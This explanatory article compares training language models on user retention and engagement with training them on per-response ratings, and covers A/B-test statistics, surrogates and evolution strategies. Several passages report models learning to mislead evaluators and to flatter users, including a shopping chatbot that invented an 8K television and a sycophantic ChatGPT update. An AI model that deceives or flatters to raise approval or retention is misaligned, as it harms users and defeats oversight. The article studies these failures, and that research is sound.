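# Training language models on population outcomes instead of individual ratings

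## What a cohort outcome is and how it differs from a rating

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing (pre-training), then tune it to answer questions usefully and in an acceptable manner. Most of that tuning relies on ratings, which are judgments by a person or another model of how good a single response is. Developers can also tune a model on cohort outcomes. A cohort outcome is a statistic about what a group of users did after using a model, such as how many came back the next week, clicked on something or paid. Companies that run chatbots already have this information.

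A per-response rating is a judgment of one response, while a cohort outcome describes a group of people, each of whom may have read dozens of responses. Nearly all the difficulties of training on outcomes come from this difference.

### How tuning on ratings works

The usual recipe goes back to OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022. The RLHF Book, a textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, lays it out in three steps (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). Developers begin by showing the pre-trained model some ten thousand questions with good answers, so that it picks up the format. Then they collect comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. On these comparisons they train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, its prediction of how well the response would score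 with people. The link between comparisons and scores is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses and $r$ is the score. Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a response that scores 2 points higher than the other should be preferred in about 88% of comparisons.

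In the last step, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Here the language model is treated as a policy $\pi$, a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Because the reward model is only an approximation, a policy optimized only for its scores ends up producing unusual responses that are scored wrongly. Developers therefore subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the model they started with.

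In the standard setup, each episode consists of one prompt and one response. Prompts come from a fixed dataset, the response doesn't affect which prompt comes next, and the score applies to the response as a whole. This makes it a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks an option and sees a reward only for that option.

### Retention, conversion, engagement and the A/B test

Retention is the share of users who come back within a stated time. *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines it for the chatbot app Chai as $S(k)/|G|$, where $G$ is a random group of new users assigned to one chatbot and $S(k)$ is the number of them who use it on day $k$.

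$$R(k)=\frac{S(k)}{|G|}$$

Companies define retention differently. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on Meta's assistant, counts users as retained if they are active between days 8 and 14 after their first active day. Someone who returns only on day 3 counts as retained under a "within seven days" rule, but not under Meta's rule or the Chai formula for day 7.

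If 10,000 people try a chatbot for the first time and 2,000 of them open it again within the next seven days, its seven-day retention is 20%. If they read an average of 20 responses each on their first day, there are 200,000 responses, 10,000 yes-or-no records of whether a person came back, and one percentage that summarizes those records.

Conversion is the share of users who take a wanted action, such as a purchase or a subscription. Engagement is a looser term for any measure of how much or how often people use a product. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) measures it as the average number of user messages per conversation. Users who score higher on one measure of engagement may score lower on another. Among users of Microsoft's chatbot Zo, *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found that the tenth with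 the longest conversations had fewer conversations overall, while the tenth with the most conversations had shorter ones. The data are correlational, so they don't show whether shortening conversations would bring people back.

Companies run A/B tests to find out whether a change to the model affected any of these numbers. They assign users at random to two versions and compare the outcomes. Retention also changes with holidays, publicity and updates to the app, but with random assignment these influences affect both groups alike. Lu and colleagues and Irvine and colleagues therefore report only differences from a baseline group.

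### Two objectives

Tuning on ratings is a search for the policy that maximises

$$J_{\text{rating}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score of the responses the policy writes to prompts drawn from the dataset $D$. The second term is the drift penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is zero when the policy matches the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and grows as the policy differs more from it, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the difference is penalized.

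An objective for outcomes starts from a person:

$$J_{\text{outcome}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim U}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P(\cdot\mid u,\pi)}\big[Z(u,h)\big]$$

A user $u$, drawn from the population $U$, and the policy produce a history $h=(x_1,y_1,\dots,x_T,y_T)$ of prompts and responses, over as many conversations as the user wants. The outcome $Z$ is 1 if the user comes back within seven days and 0 if not. For the invented chatbot, $J_{\text{outcome}}$ is 0.20. Developers can subtract the same drift penalty from this value.

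The second formula has no dataset $D$ because users write the prompts, and what they write depends on what the model told them before. A policy can therefore raise its score by changing the conversation as well as by answering better. For example, a chatbot that ends each reply with a question will get more prompts, and perhaps more return visits, whatever the quality of its replies. The second objective also counts each person once, whereas in the first, if $D$ is a sample of real traffic, a person who sends 200 prompts counts 200 times.

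More importantly, $Z$ contains no term for any single response. When a user fails to return, the record doesn't show whether the fourth answer was wrong, the ninth was rude, or the user went on holiday. But $Z$ can reflect things no rater would see, such as a recipe that read well but didn't work when the user made it.

### Three grains of signal

How hard this is to work with depends on how finely the outcome data divide.

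The easiest case is a text-level average, the outcome of one fixed text averaged over the many people who saw it. In advertising, thousands of people see the same wording, and dividing clicks by views gives its click-through rate. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta trained a model to write advertisements using such rates. Although the rate is an average over many people, it still belongs to a single text, so it can replace $r(x,y)$ in the first objective with little trouble. Chatbots seldom have such averages, because hardly any two users receive the same long answer in the same situation.

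A chatbot company does have a user-level outcome for each person, which is what that person did after many responses. Han and colleagues used this kind of data to look for early signs of retention at Meta. For each user, they had a record of the first day and a yes or no for retention in the second week. An increase of ten percentage points in a user's share of heart reactions on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, although the analysis controlled for the number of prompts the user sent on the first day, among other things. The invented chatbot yields 10,000 records of this form, each pairing about 20 responses with one yes-or-no outcome.

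The coarsest outcome is the model-level average, which is taken over all of a model version's users and responses. For the invented chatbot, it reduces 200,000 responses to one figure, 20%. Lu and colleagues compared chatbots this way over 30 days, with at least 10,000 users in each group. One chatbot, which picked one of three small models at random for each turn, retained more users than a chatbot built on OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5. This result applies to the mixture as a whole and cannot be traced to a single response or to one of the three models.

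### What counts as an outcome, and what counts as training on it

A cohort outcome, such as a retention rate, can't be split into one score per response, whereas an average of ratings such as thumbs-up marks can, however many people it covers. Han and colleagues, for example, trained a reward model on the heart reactions that users of Meta's assistant leave on about 0.1% of its messages. A model version's rate of hearts is an average over many people, but each heart is attached to one response, so the rate is still a measure of individual responses. They warn that retention can be much harder to model than reactions, since it arrives late and may have little to do with any particular reply.

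Some signals are hard to classify as either outcomes or ratings. Irvine and colleagues labelled a response as engaging if the user went on to send further messages. The label was based on behaviour rather than judgment, but because it was attached to a single response, it worked in training just as a rating would.

A company can train on outcomes without putting them into the training algorithm, by using them to choose between finished models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two separate uses of user data for one ChatGPT update. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks served as a reward signal during training. Later, the company gave the finished candidate to a small number of users and looked at aggregate metrics, including usage patterns, before deciding to launch. The usage patterns produced no gradient, meaning no computed direction in which to adjust the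 model's weights. But a company that builds several versions and keeps the one with the best return rate is still optimising, because it is searching for a policy with a high $J_{\text{outcome}}$. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* gives an example, a candidate known internally as HH. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

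The essay *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* compares the process to evolution, with updates as random mutations that survive only if they retain users. It also compares it to the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, in which an update ships if its reward is 1 and is blocked if its reward is 0. The essay describes this pressure as weak because each proposed update provides only one bit of information. It counts 92 changes to Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in October 2025, so A/B testing all of them would have supplied at most 92 bits. InstructGPT's reward model, for comparison, learned from rankings on 33,000 prompts. However, training has already shaped the candidate updates, so one bit is enough to ship an update that is sycophantic, meaning that it tells users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them.

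### The case for outcomes

Ratings are expensive. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000 and thinks it likely that teams spend millions on comparisons that never reach a final model. Outcomes, by contrast, accumulate as a by-product of running the service. Han, Wei and colleagues (2023) start from this fact in *Reinforcement Learning from Statistical Feedback*, but warn that one user's return depends on too many personal circumstances to serve directly as a reward.

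Raters may also want different things than users do. Raters follow a rulebook that the developer wrote, and someone paid to compare two explanations of a tax form does not have to file the form. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that it is still an open question whether judgments made in that setting carry over to the people who use the product.

The most serious complaint is that a response can get a high rating without helping anyone. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tuned small models on ordinary feedback signals and then asked people to check the answers. The checkers had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across three setups, while correctness barely changed. In one of the reading setups, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The time limits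 surely made the checkers easier to fool, but commercial raters also work under time pressure.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested the effect of delaying the judgment. Their chatbot advised simulated shoppers choosing among three products. Shoppers scored −1 if they bought a product without the feature they needed and 0 if they bought nothing. If they bought a suitable product, they scored higher the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option. When the researchers trained the chatbot on satisfaction straight after the chat, satisfaction rose but the shoppers' actual score fell below zero. The chatbot had learned, for example, to claim that a television had 8K resolution when none on offer did. When they trained it on ratings from evaluators who had seen how the purchase turned out, both satisfaction and actual score rose. A language model played the shoppers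 during training, but a study with human participants also favoured the later judgment.

This is good evidence for waiting until consequences are visible. It is weaker evidence for using retention, because Liang and colleagues still collected a judgment of each interaction and measured success by whether the purchase suited the shopper, not by whether the shopper came back. OpenAI argues for retention in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and cares less about time spent, because a return shows that the product was "useful enough to come back to". This argument has some merit, since a person who returns on Thursday has had time to find out whether Monday's advice worked, unlike a rater. But people also come back out of habit or loneliness, or because the chatbot flatters them, and a rise in retention from 20% to 22%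 looks the same whatever the reason. Lu and colleagues, who use retention as a metric, acknowledge that it may not match what they really care about.

A cohort outcome is also slow to measure. To learn the day-30 retention of a new version, a company has to keep the same group of users on that version for 30 days. Irvine and colleagues would like to optimise day-30 retention, but they call it challenging and expensive to measure.

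## How much a comparison of two cohorts can tell

Before a company can train on retention, it has to find out which of two model versions retains more users. Two groups of people rarely return at exactly the same rate, even when both use the same model, and an ordinary update often changes the rate by less than this chance difference.

### How many users a comparison needs

Suppose a chatbot has a seven-day retention of 20% and a new version would raise it to 20.2%. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the standard formula for the number of users $n$ needed in each arm, meaning each of the two groups:

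$$n=\frac{2\,\bar p(1-\bar p)\,(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates, 0.201, and $\delta$ is their difference, 0.002. The significance level $\alpha$ is the chance of reporting a difference when there is none, usually set at 5%. The power $1-\beta$ is the chance of detecting a true difference of size $\delta$, usually set at 80%. With these choices, the two $z$ values from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.84.

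$$n=\frac{2\times 0.201\times 0.799\times(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.002^2}\approx 630{,}000$$

The test therefore needs about 1.26 million users. It needs so many because whether a user returns is a yes-or-no outcome with a standard deviation of 0.4, which is 200 times the effect. With 630,000 users in each arm, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of its chance variation) is 0.07 percentage points. An observed difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 0.14 points. A true difference of 0.2 points is 2.8 standard errors, so about 80% of tests will find a significant difference. Because the formula squares $\delta$, an effect half as large needs four times as many users. Detecting a rise from 20% to 20.1% would take 2.5 million per arm.

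A rise in retention from 20% to 20.2% is a relative lift of 1%. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that lifts in online tests are typically below 1% and rarely above 2% or 3%. At Airbnb, 250 experiments on search raised conversion by a total of 6% over a year and a half. Most of this evidence comes from changes to websites, and replacing a whole language model can have a larger effect. With 10,000 users per group, as in Lu and colleagues' chatbot tests, a company starting from 20% retention could reliably detect a rise of about 1.6 percentage points. That may be enough to tell a good chatbot from a poor one, but not to choose between successive versions of the same chatbot.

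Small tests also produce misleading wins. If the invented chatbot of the previous section splits its 10,000 new users into two arms, a true rise of 0.2 points will reach significance only about 4% of the time. When it does, the observed rise will be at least 1.6 points, eight times the real one. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, give a formula for the chance that a significant improvement is false:

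$$P(\text{no effect}\mid\text{significant})=\frac{\alpha\pi}{\alpha\pi+(1-\beta)(1-\pi)}$$

In this formula $\pi$ is the share of tested changes that have no effect, and $\alpha$ is 0.025 because only significant results in the favourable direction count as wins. Suppose nine in ten updates do nothing and the tenth raises retention by 0.2 percentage points. With 630,000 users per arm, 22% of the wins are false, but with 5,000 per arm 84% are, so a company that relied on the smaller tests would mostly adopt updates that do nothing.

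*Power Analysis is Essential* describes a marketing study, based on 919 visits, which reported that rounded buttons raised clicks by 55%. In three repetitions, each with about two million users or more, the increases were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant.

### One comparison against thousands of ratings

If 1.26 million people try a chatbot each week, the company can run one comparison a week at this precision and learn which version retained more users. If each person reads 20 responses on their first day, they read about 25 million in total. If they leave heart reactions on 0.1% of those, as users of Meta's assistant do, the company also collects about 25,000 ratings a week, each attached to a particular response. A service with 100 million users could run about 80 comparisons at once, but it would also collect about 80 times as many ratings.

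The 2023 proposal by Han and colleagues to turn A/B tests into training preferences also needs large samples. The two groups have conversations that differ in one round of dialogue, and the algorithm returns "no result" if the groups are smaller than the sample-size formula requires. One round of dialogue probably changes retention by much less than 0.2 points, so a single preference could require more than a week's traffic.

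Counting responses instead of people doesn't help, because 20 responses to one person all reflect that person's habits. Zhou and colleagues show the size of the error with an example that measures whether sessions end in a purchase or other desired action. The standard formula, which treats sessions as independent, gives a required sample of 1,440 sessions per arm. Allowing for several sessions by the same user raises that to nearly 4,000. In one of their real tests, the correction increased the planned length from one week to four.

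Tests of rarer actions need far more users. For an action that a share $p$ of users take, detecting a relative lift $r$ requires roughly $16(1-p)/(p\,r^2)$ users per arm. In the button experiments, 47% of visitors to SeaWorld's website clicked a button, while 5.4% of visitors to a Norwegian home-improvement shop put something in their basket. Detecting a 1% lift would take about 180,000 users per arm at the first rate and 2.8 million at the second. Purchases are rarer still, and revenue also varies with the size of each order. Even on these large sites, the experiments lacked the statistical power to measure an effect on purchases or revenue. This makes it tempting for a company that wants sales to train on clicks instead.

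### Delay, seasons and novelty

If a company needs one week to enrol enough users, a test of seven-day retention takes two weeks, because the last person to join still has seven days to return. A test of day-30 retention takes more than five weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gathers the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It puts the typical experiment at three days to three months, while the companies usually track the outcomes they care about by the quarter or the year.

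Effects on retention also take time to develop. The same experts say that a change in ranking on social media takes about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, only about 15% of it is present after seven days. Detecting an effect that small would take about 45 times as many users as detecting the full one.

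Use of a chatbot also changes for reasons unrelated to the model. OpenAI's *Learning never stops* (2026) reports that Americans send ChatGPT more than 460 million messages about schoolwork in a peak week of the school year, and more than 180 million a week in summer. Random assignment keeps these changes from favouring either version, but if the new version is mainly better at homework, the results of a July test may still not hold in October. Use also varies by day of the week, with schoolwork messages climbing on Sunday evenings, so companies usually run tests for whole weeks.

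Novelty is harder to deal with, because it affects only the group with the new version. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a test in which Microsoft's news homepage replaced a button for Outlook.com with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%, but the gain on the button then shrank rapidly from day to day. The researchers think people were clicking because the button no longer did what they expected. Microsoft stopped the test early. Use of a new feature sometimes grows instead, as people learn what it is good for. A chatbot with a new personality could show either pattern.

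Most participants in the workshop behind *Evaluating for the Long Term* thought that effects change in size much more often than in direction. At Pinterest, for example, a badging feature raised daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% later. But the participants named content quality as one exception. When Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant, people put more effort into rewording their queries and gradually came back less often. Facebook removed some of its quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active than other users by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years it was less active. Chatbot updates often change the quality of the answers, so for chatbots this exception may matter more than the general rule.

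### Averages over the users who remain

Random assignment makes two groups similar at the start of a test, but a statistic that leaves out the people who quit may compare groups that are no longer similar. For example, suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, of whom 500 use it for 10 minutes a day and 500 for 50, an average of 30 minutes. An update then drives away half of the light users and changes nothing for anyone else. Total use falls from 30,000 to 27,500 minutes a day, but engagement per active user rises by 22%, to 36.7 minutes, although none of the 750 remaining users spends more time on the chatbot than before.

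The share of users who are still active, which has dropped from 100% to 75%, exposes the loss. Multiplying the two numbers gives the average over everyone assigned to the version:

$$0.75\times 36.7=27.5\text{ minutes}$$

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports such a pair for Meta's chatbot characters, with "breadth" averaged over all users in a group and "depth" averaged over only the active ones. Training on depth alone would favour updates that drive light users away, even if nobody intended it.

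Retention as Lu and colleagues define it avoids this error because the denominator includes everyone assigned to a chatbot. The share of week-three users who return in week four is subject to the error, because the model has already influenced who is still using the chatbot in week three. Averages per session have the same weakness. If an update may change how many sessions people have, Zhou and colleagues advise testing the number of sessions per user as a separate outcome.

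The length of a test also affects who takes part. Someone who opens an app once a month has roughly a one-in-four chance of appearing in a one-week experiment, while a daily user is certain to appear. Sigerson and colleagues call this activity bias. A version that pleases heavy users and puts off occasional ones will therefore look better in a short test than it is.

### Surrogates

The usual answer to delay is a surrogate, a quick measurement that stands in for the slow outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several quick measurements into one prediction. The method uses two sets of data. In older records, the company can see each user's early behaviour $S$, background characteristics $X$ and eventual outcome $Y$. In the new experiment, it knows which version $W$ each user received, along with $S$ and $X$, but it doesn't have $Y$ yet. It first uses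 the old records to estimate the surrogate index, which is the average outcome of people with a given early behaviour and background:

$$\mu(s,x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S=s,\;X=x]$$

It then calculates the index for everyone in the experiment and compares the averages of the two arms. With random assignment, the estimated effect is

$$\hat\tau=\text{average of }\mu(S,X)\text{ with the new version}-\text{average of }\mu(S,X)\text{ with the old version}$$

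Suppose half of a chatbot's new users start a second conversation on their first day. In the old records, 30% of these users were still using the chatbot on day 30, compared with 10% of the others, so overall retention was 20%. If a new version raises the share who start a second conversation from 50% to 52%, the index predicts day-30 retention of 20.4%. The company has this estimate after one day. It also needs fewer users, because each user's index value is either 10% or 30%, which varies much less than actual retention. Detecting a rise of 0.4 percentage points takes about 10,000 users per arm with the index, compared with 160,000 with retention itself.

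The prediction is right only under strong conditions. The main one is surrogacy, which requires that the treatment affect the slow outcome only through the surrogates:

$$W\perp Y\mid S,X$$

Once the company knows a user's early behaviour and background, knowing which version the person used must not improve its forecast of the outcome. Another condition, comparability, requires the relation between early behaviour and outcome to be the same in the experiment as in the old records. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes both conditions as forms of invariance, meaning that the same relation has to hold with and without the treatment, and in both old and new data.

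A flattering chatbot would break the surrogacy condition, because two people with identical first days would have different chances of still being there on day 30, depending on which version they used. Suppose the new version praises every business plan and 60% of new users start a second conversation on the first day, so the index predicts 22% retention on day 30. But some of these people act on the praise, find that the plan was bad and stop trusting the chatbot. If only 22% of those with a second conversation are still there on day 30, instead of 30%, overall retention is 17.2%. The index has then risen by two points while actual retention has fallen by nearly three.

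Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. If past advertisements were informative, clicks will predict purchases. But a clickbait advertisement raises clicks without making anyone want the product. They suggest adding more surrogates, such as time spent on the seller's website. This would help with a chatbot only if some early measurement detected the harm, but a person who believes bad advice may behave for weeks just like someone who received good advice.

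Surrogacy can also fail without flattery. People with a lot of free time may chat more on the first day and stay longer. A version that leads busy people to have a second conversation doesn't give them more free time, so the old relation between early chatting and retention will overstate the version's effect. The company can't check for these problems with its two data sets, because neither contains the version, the early behaviour and the final outcome together.

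The method has worked well in some settings. Athey and colleagues tested it on a job-training programme in California and found that employment, earnings and welfare records from the first six quarters were enough to estimate effects over nine years. *PROXIMA* (2026) cites an evaluation of 200 A/B tests at Netflix, in which predictions from 14 days of data agreed with 63-day outcomes 95% of the time. Precision for launch decisions was lower, at 79%, so the later data would not have supported about a fifth of the launches that the early data supported. The treatments in both cases were ordinary ones that nobody had optimised against the surrogate.

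Platform experts are more cautious about indices learned from observational records. In a 21-month advertising experiment on the music service Pandora, several methods based on such records gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, some with the wrong sign. Sigerson and colleagues warn that an index's narrow error margins don't account for this kind of bias. Many participants found it hard to beat the short-term version of the desired outcome, such as first-week activity as a stand-in for later activity. Spotify takes another approach to podcast recommendations. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) treats early signals as imperfect indicators and updates the forecast as more data arrive.

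Companies can also learn surrogates from past experiments, and the workshop participants preferred this method where there are enough long experiments. It can also mislead, because some test groups contain more keen users than others by chance, and these groups score higher both early and late. Early and late effects will then seem related across many experiments even if no treatment had any effect. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random and measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other.

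A surrogate that predicted long-term outcomes in past experiments can stop predicting them once a company optimises it. One workshop participant gave the example of engagement on day 7, which may have predicted engagement on day 60 until a team began sending everyone a notification every seven days. Training a language model on a surrogate carries the same risk, because training will favour any change that raises the early number, including changes that were absent from the old data. A new model version also stays in use and keeps affecting users after the early measurement, which by itself violates the classical surrogacy condition.

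Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment". For a chatbot company, this means keeping some users on an old version for months. If the company keeps updating the new version during that time, the experiment will measure the effect of a series of models. Estimating the long-term effect of the latest one is still an open problem.

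## Turning one number for a cohort into a change in the model

A company can use the retention rates of two versions to decide which one to keep, but not to work out how to change the model's weights to make the next version better. A small change in the weights makes each possible response slightly more or less likely, so the average outcome over many users changes smoothly and has a slope. The company can't calculate this slope because it has no formula for how people behave, but it can estimate it by varying the model's behaviour at random and recording what users do. Nie and colleagues, who tune Meta's chatbot characters for engagement, therefore go too far when they call such metrics "inherently non-differentiable" and conclude that direct optimisation is impossible. The difficulty is getting enough users for the estimate. The number needed depends on whether the company varies whole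 models, one response at a time, or every response at once.

### Picking the best of several models

The simplest method is to build several models, give each to a random group of users and keep the one with the highest retention. Suppose a company tests eight variants of the invented chatbot on 40,000 new users each. The variants' true retention rates have a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Each measured rate has a chance error of about 0.2 points, since $\sqrt{0.2\times 0.8/40{,}000}=0.002$.

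On average, the variant with the highest measured rate will appear to beat the typical variant by 0.40 points, but its true lead will be only 0.20. This is the winner's curse. A variant can come out on top because it is good or because its group happened to contain more people who would have returned anyway, and the top variant usually has some of both advantages. The size of the correction follows from Bayes' rule if both the true rates and the errors are normally distributed:

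$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_i\mid y_i]=\mu+b\,(y_i-\mu),\qquad b=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the measured rate of variant $i$, $\theta_i$ is its true rate and $\mu$ is the average over all variants. The true rates have standard deviation $\tau$ and the measurement errors have standard deviation $s$. When $\tau$ and $s$ are equal, $b$ is one half, so half of the apparent lead is real. With a tenth as many users per group, $b$ would fall to about 0.09.

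Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish the error in the winner's estimate from regret, which is the loss from choosing a variant that isn't truly the best. In the example, the best of the eight variants leads the average by 0.28 points, so the regret is about 0.08. Correcting the estimates doesn't reduce this loss. With groups of equal size, the correction shrinks every lead in the same proportion and leaves the ranking unchanged. In their simulations, the uncorrected estimates did well at picking the variant to deploy. The correction matters when a company wants to know how much it has gained. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) notes that the error in the winner's estimate typically grows with the noise and with any threshold, such as statistical significance, that a result must pass.

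Testing more variants doesn't help much unless the company also has more users. If it splits the same 320,000 people among 30 variants instead of eight, it is more likely to include a very good model, but it measures each one less precisely. The winner's true lead falls slightly, to 0.19 points. Choosing one variant out of eight also provides at most three bits of information about how to build the next eight.

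In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) ran eight rounds of this kind of search on Ash, a mental-health chatbot. They left the model's weights unchanged and varied its system prompt, the written instructions it receives before each conversation. In each round, language-model agents analysed recent conversations and wrote new prompts, which clinicians reviewed. The company then tested one to three candidates against the current prompt for about 48 hours. It promoted the candidate with the best next-day retention, provided it was not less safe or more sycophantic. This condition mattered in the fourth round, when one candidate had acceptable retention but was sycophantic in 13.8% of its messages, compared with 2.7% for the current prompt.

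Multiplying the winners' measured gains gives a 29.4% relative improvement in next-day retention over the eight rounds. Zhu and colleagues then applied the shrinkage formula. They estimated that the true relative gains of the 19 candidates had a spread of 1.88 percentage points, while the average standard error was 3.05 points. The first round's winner had a measured gain of 5.91% with a standard error of 5 points, which shrank to 1.63%. The seventh round's winner had a smaller gain of 3.09%, but it was measured more precisely and shrank only to 1.91%. The corrected total improvement is 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%.

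Even this corrected figure depends heavily on the estimated average effect of all candidates. The formula pulls each winner's estimate towards that average, which Zhu and colleagues put at +1.02%, and seven promotions at that rate account for more than half of the 13.2%. The average comes from 19 noisy measurements, so it has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points, which the interval doesn't account for. If the true average were zero, the total would be about 7.6%. Keeping a group of users on the original prompt would have resolved this uncertainty, but company policy didn't allow leaving people on a prompt that staff believed was worse. The search probably raised retention, but the size of the increase is still quite uncertain.

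### Estimating a direction from random changes

Picking a winner throws away what the company learned about the other variants. Evolution strategies use all of them. The method starts from the current weights $\theta$ and makes $K$ copies, adding a different set of small random numbers $\sigma\varepsilon_i$ to the weights of each copy. Each copy then gets a score $R_i$, which could be the retention of the users who received it. The update is an average of the random changes, weighted by how far each copy scored above or below the others:

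$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_i\,\varepsilon_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\text{standard deviation of the }R\text{'s}}$$

The step size is $\alpha$. The update gives changes a positive weight if they went with high scores and a negative weight if they went with low scores, so the model moves away from the low-scoring ones. It needs one score per copy and no information about individual responses, so it suits a model-level average.

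Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* that this can work for models with billions of weights, although researchers had long assumed that such models have far too many directions to try. They adjusted all the weights of seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 copies per step. On Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, accuracy rose by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with about 21 for GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. One model with 3 billion parameters went from 10% to 60.5% with evolution strategies and to 32.5% with the best alternative. Thirty copies may be enough only when starting from a pre-trained model, since *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that pre-training itself requires large populations of copies.

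*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer et al., 2026) explains why 30 copies are enough. Each random change moves the weights a tiny distance in the useful direction and an enormous distance in irrelevant ones. Averaging the changes preserves the useful part, while the irrelevant parts partly cancel. Even so, with 30 copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, each update moves the weights about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one. This does surprisingly little harm to the models. When the researchers instead applied only the best of the 30 changes, scaled down to the length of a normal update, the model improved more slowly.

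Their analysis also gives the cost of noisy scores. If the score changes linearly with the weights near the current model, the expected gain per step is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta R]=\alpha\,\|g\|\,\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}}$$

where $\|g\|$ is the steepness of the slope, $\tau=\sigma\|g\|$ is the true spread of scores among the copies and $s$ is the measurement noise. With noise equal to the true spread, a step achieves 71% of the gain it would have with perfect measurement. With noise ten times the spread, it achieves 10%. The noise doesn't make the step any shorter, because the weights $w_i$ always have the same overall size. The model moves just as far, in a more random direction, and random movement has a cost of its own wherever the score falls off on all sides of the current weights. If the noise is large enough, the average step makes the model worse.

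Qiu and colleagues could score a copy almost instantly with an automatic check that gives the same result every time, whereas retention takes days to measure and is noisy. If 1.26 million people are divided among 30 copies, each copy has 42,000 users, and the noise is again about 0.2 points. That would be tolerable if the copies' true retention rates also differed by 0.2 points, but random changes to the weights may well have smaller effects on retention. Time is a harder limit, because each training step needs the result of the one before. Dailey and colleagues trained for 500 steps. With seven-day retention, each step would take two weeks if enrolment takes a week, so 500 steps would take 19 years. With next-day retention and two days per step, they would take almost three years.

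On a live service, the method would also give almost everyone in the experiment a worse model than the one the company already had. In the experiments by Dailey and colleagues, the current model kept improving even though almost every copy scored worse than it did for nearly all of training. Copies with smaller random changes were sometimes better than the current model, but noise hid the differences among them and training made much less progress.

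### Testing one response at a time

A company can ask a narrower question and test whether one particular response brings people back. *Reinforcement Learning from Statistical Feedback*, the 2023 proposal by Han and colleagues, turns such tests into training data. In the one exchange where the two groups' conversations differ, one group receives response $y_1$ and the other receives $y_2$. For retention, the standard statistic for comparing the groups is

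$$z=\frac{\hat p_1-\hat p_2}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{M_1}+\frac{1}{M_2}\right)}}$$

where $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$ are the two retention rates, $\hat p$ is the rate for both groups together, and $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the group sizes. (The statistic printed in the paper uses the first group's size and variance twice, apparently by mistake.) If the difference is significant and the groups are large enough, the response with the higher retention becomes the preferred one. From then on, training works as it does with human ratings: the preferences train a reward model, and its scores train the language model.

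The proposal also covers tests of several responses at once. Eight candidate responses need eight groups, which gives 28 pairwise comparisons, and the Elo system turns these into a ranking. But 28 tests at the 5% level will produce 1.4 significant differences on average even if all eight responses are equally good. For outcomes that arrive at different times, such as clicks, next-day retention and 30-day retention, Han and colleagues suggest a separate reward model for each. The company can update the language model as each result comes in, or combine all the rewards into one weighted score, using predictions for any that haven't arrived.

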